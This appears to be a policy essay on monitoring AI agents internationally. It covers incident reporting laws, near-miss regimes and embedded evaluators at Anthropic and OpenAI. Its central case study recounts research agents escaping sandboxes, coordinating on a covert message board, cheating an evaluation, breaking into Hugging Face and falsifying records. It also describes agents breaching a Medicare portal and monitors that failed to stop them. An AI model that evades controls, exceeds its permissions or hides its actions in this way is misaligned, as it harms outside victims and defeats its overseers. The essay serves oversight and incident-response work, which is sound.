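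For payments, regulators could adapt a scale that Stein used to classify tools. At the lower levels, an agent can only view payment information or create a payment request, while at the two higher levels it can pay through an outside service or transfer money directly. A rule could require registration at those two levels once the agent is allowed to spend more than a set amount. The rule should apply to what the agent is allowed to do rather than the tools it has, because an agent with a browser can pay without a special payment tool.

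Small firms could reasonably complain about the paperwork, but a spending threshold would exempt most of them. Companies might also object that they change their agents every week. If they registered an agent's maximum permissions instead of its exact set-up, they would need to update the entry only when they raised a limit. A regulator could keep the details confidential, since a public list of agents with access to money would help competitors and thieves.

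Some companies would fail to register, deliberately or because they did not realise an agent had gained a new power. Banks could catch some of these cases by asking for a registration number before allowing an agent to make large transfers. But a registered agent may still be unsafe, and a regulator that never inspects the entries will learn little from them.

### A minimal quarterly data request

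An international body could ask for useful data before any of these proposals becomes law. It should start with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then approach large suppliers of business agents and Chinese developers, whose products often run on their own models. Only the EU AI Office could require answers, and only if it needed them to enforce the AI Act.

A quarterly schedule seems realistic. In a June report on the economic use of its models, Anthropic (2026) published separate monthly data for its Claude apps and for customers who connect their own software. Companies that don't want to reveal their size could set their first quarter's total to 100 and report later quarters relative to it. OpenAI already does something similar in its charts of Codex's growth.

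| Item | What the company would report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Agent runs and tool calls, with scheduled or automatically triggered runs shown separately | Shows how much work agents do, including when nobody is present |
| Type of action | Tool calls that read, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one | Separates looking at data from changing it |
| Human control | Share of actions that a person approved, share that ran without approval, and how often people stopped an agent | Shows whether supervision is changing |
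| Time without human input | Median, 99th and 99.9th percentiles | Reveals unusually long runs that an average would hide |
| Size of delegated work | Share of users who hand over tasks longer than eight human hours, and share who run three or more agents at once | Shows how far people rely on agents for large projects |
| Sensitive uses | Actions involving payments, medical records, security or essential services | Tells regulators where to look more closely |
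| Changes to products | New tools, memory features and default permissions, with dates | Helps to explain sudden changes in the other figures |
| Data quality | Products left out, definitions used, and error rates from a sample checked by people | Shows which comparisons are safe to make |

The body should ask for totals as well as percentages. If irreversible actions rise from 0.8% to 1.2% of tool calls while the number of calls quadruples, agents are taking six times as many irreversible actions, even though the percentage has risen by only half.

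## Collect and investigate incidents

Quarterly totals can show that agents are taking more irreversible actions, but a monitoring body needs accounts of individual incidents to learn how any one of those actions went wrong. The best-documented incident so far is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed it 70 days after the first sign of trouble, but only one day after realising that the attackers were its own agents. A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have made very little difference, because nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI recognised the problem.

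### From a stray note to a break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and many had no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. On 12 May, an agent left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet, and over the following weeks the agents turned the service into an improvised message board, according to OpenAI's main account of the case, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

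In early July the agents used the service so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI's security team opened an incident on 5 July, removed some of the agents' access and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The company then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began to look for help in other companies' systems.

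From 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into parts of OpenAI's network, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Others wrote that it was unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

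Much of this cheating was unnecessary. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they had read the test's public documentation and expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models that other developers download. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

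### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Days since the first message | What happened, and who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 0 | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message. OpenAI's account mentions nobody who noticed. |
| Late May | about 14 | An internal OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | 46 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. On-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop. |
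| 5 July | 54 | OpenAI's security team opens an incident, led by people who do not know about the message board. |
| 11 July | 60 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion within days. |
| 16 July | 65 | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose agents they were. |
| 20 July | 69 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents. |
| 21 July | 70 | OpenAI tells the public. |
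| 26 August | 106 | OpenAI and METR publish their accounts. |
| 21 September | 132 | The UN Scientific Panel publishes its brief, 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure. |

OpenAI says some of its staff knew the most important facts roughly six weeks before the break-in, but those facts did not reach the people who ran the response in July. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. It reported the attack to the police without knowing which model the attacker had used. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about its own network prompted OpenAI to start the investigation that found its agents were responsible.

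OpenAI's account also changed as it learned more. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions. On 5 August, at a security conference, it first described the message board, and on 26 August it explained that many agents had kept attacking although they already had an answer. Early accounts of accidents are often wrong, and OpenAI labelled its first one preliminary. But an incident register that accepted no updates after the first report would still list the wrong reason for the attacks.

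OpenAI announced what its agents had done before it had stopped them all. It began halting the evaluation runs on 19 July. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company shut down the research models on 23 July, stopped training and inference on 25 July, and found one last active copy on 29 July. A reporting form should therefore record both when the company began to respond and when the last agent stopped.

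### Misalignment, weak control or corporate conduct?

In its press release on the brief, the UN Scientific Panel warns that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. This is misalignment, a graver concern than neglected cybersecurity, and OpenAI's training records support a good part of that interpretation. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents probed off-limits systems more and more often, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. Some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and carried on. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all of them small in scale.

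But whatever goals training had produced, the agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their set-up. When OpenAI later tested a model on the same kind of task with ChatGPT's normal instructions and scaffold, its tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The UN Scientific Panel also says that stopping these agents does not show that humans will keep control of more capable ones. This is true, but it would be true after any successful response, so it is little help in judging how likely a worse outcome is, and the Panel does not estimate that likelihood.

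Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a middle position between AI safety researchers and security professionals. They consider the incident mainly a security failure that known methods of AI control would have prevented. AI control means limiting the harm an agent can do even if its goals are bad. Unlike many security professionals, they don't think control is a solved problem, and they expect it to need heavy investment as agents improve. They would put additional money into control before alignment, and they want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

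The strongest evidence for this view comes from OpenAI, which had monitors that read agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result makes the monitor look better than it is, because OpenAI had improved it using lessons from this incident. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had not seen. Better detection alone would not have been enough, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

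Kapoor and Narayanan are also somewhat reassured that the problem came to light early, while agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. They admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

The third reading blames the company's decisions. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the first sighting by OpenAI staff, which they date to 26 May, and the discovery of the last active copy. In that time the company took no shutdown action after the sighting, overrode an alert, and restarted the evaluations two days after finding that agents had administrator access to an internal system. It had also deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work. Tucker and colleagues also blame the company. They object that the Panel, in saying "agent activity" caused a service to fail, leaves out the people who built and ran the system.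 They also ask why the Panel chose this case for its first brief, and suspect that the choice encouraged it to focus its answer on agents.

This reading is better at explaining why the incident lasted so long than why some agents joined the attack while others with access to the same message board refused. A tester needs to know why the agents differed to predict what the next model will do. Nguyen and colleagues also go too far when they say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI eventually stopped them, but its first attempt failed within days.

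Outsiders have checked much of the evidence about the agents but almost none of the evidence about the managers, which affects how far each reading can be trusted. OpenAI let METR's team study the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, a period that excluded the late-May sighting and the response after 13 July. The company's own investigation was also out of scope. Until outsiders check the evidence about the managers, the corporate reading rests on OpenAI's own disclosures, though these already contain enough missed warnings to make it convincing.

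A good reporting form does not have to choose between the readings, because each leads to questions that the others would miss.

| Reading | What the form should ask |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | What did the instructions allow, and what did the agent do? In what share of runs? Did training reward similar behaviour? Did the agent hide anything? |
| Weak control | Which safeguards were on, and which were off? Which one should have stopped the agent? How long did each step take from the first alert to the last agent stopping? |
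| Corporate conduct | Who first saw a sign, and whom did they tell? Who approved weaker safeguards? Who decided to continue or restart, and what did they know? |

The most useful of these questions for a company to answer within the first few days would be who first saw a sign, because the answer would have led investigators to the late-May sighting.

### Incidents that came to light late

Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, but the Australian government learned only in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had in June breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Both judgements are reasonable. A government that doesn't know about a breach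 cannot check which records someone has seen or change the passwords.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June. At the planning rate, agents' time horizons more than double between May and October, so a case from May is already out of date if it becomes public in October. The delay also made early reassurances unreliable. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, and only a few cases in which its models had used other people's accounts on public services. OpenAI was honest about what it had found so far, but its search was unfinished, and readers could easily have taken the statement as a final count.

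A company that searches its old logs thoroughly will find more cases than one that never looks, so the 19 cases at OpenAI do not show that its agents are worse than anyone else's. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing before release. UK AISI has also published an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing, so an international channel should take reports from government testers as well as companies. If a large developer reports no cases, a monitor should ask how it searched for them.

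### What the law requires companies to report

Since January 2026, California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a normal deadline of 72 hours for developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

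In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates and a final report. Article 73 contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which will matter mainly from December 2027.

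| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Normal deadline | Must the company tell a victim abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours | No |
| EU, Article 55 and code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
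| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, less for the gravest cases | No |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody | Any body that adopts it | None | No |

The last column has the same answer in every row, and this is the most important gap for an international body. None of these duties would have required anyone to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. Data protection laws don't fill the gap well either, because they usually place the duty on the organisation that holds the data, which may not know that an agent has been in its systems.

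The definitions also leave out many incidents. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and neither Hugging Face nor Medicare suffered any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This might cover OpenAI's agents, which cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, but the company's lawyers could dispute almost every part of the definition. The EU code explicitly includes cybersecurity breaches and fits the case much better. But the main model in the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers the attacks.

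A shorter deadline would not have produced an earlier warning either. If the deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI realised what had happened, New York's three-day limit would have expired on 23 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August, but OpenAI had already gone public on 21 July. If they had run from the sighting on 26 May, they would have expired on 29 May and 10 June, at least a month before the break-in. The event that triggers the deadline therefore matters much more than whether the company has three days or 15 to report.

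Regulators can also question companies directly, as the European Commission has done with OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. These inquiries can compel companies to hand over documents they would not volunteer. But officials can ask only about incidents they have heard of, and the answers usually go to one government.

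The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (February 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that different countries can record the same facts. It creates no duty to report. The OECD's separate incident monitor uses AI to write entries from press articles, and has at least two entries for this case. *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) describes a single rogue agent, which understates the number of agents by several hundred. *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), added nine days later, describes a group that had communicated secretly for months. Anyone counting entries would record two incidents instead of one. The monitor is still useful for noticing cases quickly, but an official register needs one reference number for each case and a person who merges duplicates.

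### What to borrow from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Nuclear power offers the closest precedent for warning other countries. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. As with Hugging Face, those affected found out before those responsible told them. Within months, governments agreed a convention that requires a state to notify any country its accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

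An AI version would need one more step, because a company usually learns of an incident before its government does. National law would have to make the company warn the victim and its own government, which would then alert the governments of any other countries affected. The company should warn the victim first, without waiting for officials. OpenAI already warns victims voluntarily in some cases. It said in July that it was notifying the owners of the services whose accounts its models had used.

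International bodies should also collect reports of near misses, as nuclear regulators do. Britain's nuclear regulator publishes six-monthly reports on the Sellafield site, and *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) lists several events from the latest one. Lead shielding blocks fell about six metres. In September, a compressor that supplied air to workers in protective suits failed, the back-up supply failed too, and the workers had to evacuate. An inspector who reads this can investigate why both supplies failed together without waiting for someone to suffocate.

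The equivalent for an AI agent is an event in which it crosses a limit, or tries to, without harming anyone outside. The late-May sighting at OpenAI was one. But agents run so often that no office could read a full report on every blocked attempt. If a developer runs agents ten million times a month and one run in 10,000 triggers a safeguard, it has 1,000 blocked attempts to report each month. An international channel could sort events by how far the agent got.

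| What the agent did | What the company sends | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Entered another organisation's system, or used its data or accounts, without permission | A direct warning to the victim, and a report to the national authority | 24 hours |
| Got past a control, used a forbidden channel or falsified a record, but stayed inside the company | A report to the national authority | 72 hours |
| Tried to do one of these things, but a safeguard stopped it | The number of attempts and the total number of runs | Every quarter |

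The time limit for reporting should start when any employee or monitoring system detects good evidence that the event happened, even if nobody yet knows why. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report to its national authority around 29 May, 43 days before the break-in. Someone with no stake in finishing the evaluation would then have had a chance to ask whether it should continue. The report might still have changed nothing, because an official could have misjudged it as OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged the alert in June.

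The first report has to be short, because the people who know most are also trying to stop the agents. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, solves this by requiring information in stages. Operators of important services send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The authorities must also inform any other member states affected by the incident. AI developers could report in the same stages, and send a correction whenever an earlier report turns out to be wrong.

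Companies and employees will report little if every report leads to a lawsuit or a dismissal. American pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names before it shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

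Tucker and colleagues, who want corporate liability at the centre of the response, could fairly worry that such protection would let AI companies escape blame by confessing. It should therefore cover only prompt reports of near misses. If a company reported a blocked or contained event on time, regulators would not fine it on the basis of that report. The company would lose this protection if it reported late, hid facts or ignored the same warning twice. Victims could still sue for any harm, and investigators could still use evidence found elsewhere.

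Employees need a way to report incidents without going through their managers. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers in California, but workers in other countries may have no such protection. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Even if the company had other reasons, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to report. An international office could take confidential reports from staff anywhere and pass on only the technical facts.

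### Who should investigate

METR's investigation was an advance, since few companies would let outsiders read the records of an embarrassing failure within weeks. But its terms show how far AI incident investigation is from aviation's. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company chose which dates they could examine, supplied about 1,300 transcripts, and could redact any non-public information except the scope and basic terms of the work. The team took no payment but used around $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It relied on AI agents to read most of the material and described them as often unreliable.

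Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. They also acknowledge that in some editing decisions they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, a pressure that investigators will always face if they need an invitation.

International aviation rules require the country where an accident happens to investigate it. Its investigators decide what to examine, and their only purpose is to prevent another accident, so courts and regulators deal with blame separately. Countries that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft can each send a representative. France's air accident bureau, the BEA, publishes a list of notified events, *Safety investigations*, so outsiders can see that a case exists long before its final report.

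The same arrangement would work for the earlier example of a booking agent that wrongly cancels a Japanese hotel's reservations. Japan would lead the investigation, and the United States, Kenya and France would send experts and obtain records from their own companies. If the incident happened inside a developer, as one did at OpenAI, the developer's home country would lead, and the victim's country would have a right to take part. National institutes in the International Network could supply many of the experts, and evaluators who already work inside developers could preserve logs in the first hours after an incident.

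Aviation's timetable is a poorer model. The goal under its rules is a final report within a year, and many investigations take longer. The airline association IATA treats late reports as a safety problem, under the heading *Impact of Delayed or Missing Final Investigation Reports on Flight Safety*. A late report still helps in aviation because an aircraft type stays in service for decades. But if a report on an AI agent took a year, agents' time horizons would have doubled three times before it appeared. OpenAI published a detailed account 36 days after its disclosure, and the UN Scientific Panel produced a brief in 62. A 90-day limit for the main findings therefore looks achievable, with a later supplement if the evidence requires one.

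### How warnings should travel

Cybersecurity teams already pass warnings across borders every day. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) alerted readers in Thailand on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the hack. ThaiCERT could issue this warning only because Hugging Face had chosen to publish. If the company had not, Thai users of the platform would have had no reason to change their access credentials.

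These networks could also carry reports of AI incidents, but information would need to flow in both directions. When Hugging Face saw an unknown agent in its systems, it had no quick way to ask every large developer whether the agent was theirs. An international contact point could confidentially send the attacker's traces to the main developers, who would each have a day to search their logs and reply. This might have identified OpenAI's agents before Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly, although it would not help against a criminal running a downloaded model.

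Responders also need tools that work during an emergency. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models. Developers could approve national response teams in advance, so that no victim has to apply for access during an attack.

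The channel would need at least two hosts. The OECD has the definitions and a reporting framework, so it could keep the register of cases, but China is not a member. The UN Scientific Panel includes experts from every region and could receive a regular digest with company secrets removed. Warnings should go directly between national contact points, since neither body works around the clock. Technical details that would help an attacker should go first to the maker of the faulty software and stay out of the shared record until the flaw is fixed.

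### Under-reporting, late recognition and redaction

No register will be complete, but a monitor can estimate how much it misses by comparing two independent lists. Suppose developers report *a* incidents in a year, victims and outside researchers report *b*, and *c* appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the total number is roughly:

total = a × b / c

If developers report 40 incidents, victims report 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The register would contain 58 of them, so about 42 would be missing. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. It works less well here because a spectacular incident is likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The result is therefore best read as a minimum, and it does not cover incidents that neither developers nor victims could have noticed.

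Late recognition is harder to fix with a rule, because developers cannot report an incident they have not recognized. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, before this change, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. An international body could ask every developer whether it has such a rule, how often staff have used it and how long each of the last five pauses took to begin. It could also ask developers to search old logs whenever another company reports a new kind of incident, as OpenAI did after July.

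Some redaction is necessary, because a full account of a break-in can teach others to repeat it. But it is a problem when the company under investigation decides alone what to remove. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, while the public version could quote only 30 and had to paraphrase others. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omits the instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents disobeyed a clear limit or never received one, which is the main point in dispute between the misalignment and corporate readings.

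A better rule would let the company propose redactions and give the final decision to the lead investigator, with a short period for appeal. The published report should state what kind of information was removed and whether it affects the conclusions. National authorities would keep the full version so that investigators of later incidents could check whether the same thing had happened before.

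## See inside developers before release

OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, so an international body that followed only the company's products would have had no reason to know the model existed. The most capable agents usually do their first work inside the companies that build them. Outsiders can learn about that work only with access to those companies, and for now the companies mostly set the terms of that access.

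### Why public models are a late indicator

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists separate dates for internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release. In mid-July 2026, the date that Anthropic's August risk report covers, only the company's own staff could use its most capable model, Model 2.

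If time horizons double every four months and a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, the best public agent can handle tasks only half as long as the best internal one. With an eight-month delay, it can handle tasks only a quarter as long. Rules tied to release, such as many of the AI Act's duties, start only after that delay and may never apply to a model that isn't sold.

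*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A misaligned model could do serious damage during internal use, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo now works inside OpenAI as an evaluator, so it has a stake in this argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, because the trouble began during training and no test of a finished model could have caught it.

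### Forms of access, from shallow to deep

A published risk report gives outsiders the least access, because the company chooses the questions, writes the answers and removes whatever it wants to keep private. Anthropic's August report is still useful because it covers unreleased models and describes how the company reviews a model before staff start using it.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of that report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it made the estimate sound further from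 two than it was.

Outside reviewers can correct some of these problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

In a pre-release test, an outside team examines an early version of the model. OpenAI lets these teams use their own methods, and for GPT-5 they tested deception, long autonomous tasks and hacking, among other things. But the company decides which teams can test and which version they get. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, because anyone can download those models.

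A time-limited investigation, such as METR's six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, can also cover a company's records and procedures. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including those models' unedited reasoning. Evaluators with employee-like access stay longer and can look for problems that nobody has told them about.

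Government examiners would have the strongest position because they would not need the developer's permission. Bank supervisors already work inside some large banks, but most government testing of AI still depends on the developer's cooperation. When UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published its own report on the incident in August 2026, although it had itself left internet access on during the test. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, and some bills in the US Congress would go further by placing examiners inside companies.

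| Form of access | Who chooses the questions | Who can redact | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report | The company | The company | The company's edited version |
| Test before release | The company sets the scope and the testers choose methods | Depends on the contract | Usually a summary |
| Time-limited investigation | Both sides agree on them | Usually the company | Findings, with a note on redactions |
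| Employee-like access, as METR has at Anthropic | METR, within a broad remit | Anthropic, within limits | METR's conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto |
| Embedded pilots at OpenAI | Both sides agree on a scope | OpenAI | Findings, but not on internal-only models in at least one pilot |
| Government examiners | The government, within the law | The government | Whatever the law allows, which may be little |

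### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices. EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, with less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

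Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. Gyges's objection that Anthropic can withdraw access is harder to answer, since a bank cannot shut out its supervisor after a bad report.

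OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, and Goodfire and Transluce, which both study how models work and behave. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The announcement says the pilot's terms are not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which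 will also receive the unredacted findings.

The most important restriction is that Transluce may publish results only about released models, although it will have access to at least one internal model. The public will therefore learn more from this pilot about models that outsiders can already test, but nothing about internal ones. Transluce will at least publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

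Apollo Research has more time. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls during training, evaluation or internal use. But if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts them, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

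Access to internal chat could have helped evaluators in the Hugging Face case, where some employees knew about the agents' message board weeks before the security team did. An evaluator who saw only test results would probably have missed that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. The published terms support both points.

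### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

The deepest published study so far examines how much AI speeds up AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on computing, staffing, AI use and unreleased models' scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

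METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

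When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result. They also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

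Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator who saw it might have reached a different figure.

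Public data alone give a weaker signal of acceleration. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP, an American think tank, noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A monitoring body that sees only released models could therefore miss a change in the trend.

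### Why research automation matters to a monitor

If AI speeds up AI research, every interval in a monitoring plan may become too long. For example, if the doubling time of agents' time horizons fell from four months to two, horizons would grow 64-fold in a year instead of eightfold. They would grow 2.8-fold between quarterly checks instead of 1.7-fold, so a body would have to check every six weeks to keep up as well as it does now.

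This is an illustration, not a forecast. METR measured progress on a benchmark index, not in time horizons, and the four-month planning figure already includes any acceleration that has reached public models. A body that halved that figure because of METR's study would count some progress twice. It would do better to decide now how the schedule would change if the doubling time fell, and to check for such a fall at every update.

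Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how the process could compound. Her simple model assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods:

speed-up in discoveries = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experimental computing)

If experimental computing grows no faster than before, labour must speed up fourfold for discoveries to come twice as fast. Training compute also contributes to models' ability, so Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires discoveries to come two to three times as fast, which implies a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. She thinks the present figure may be about ten, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

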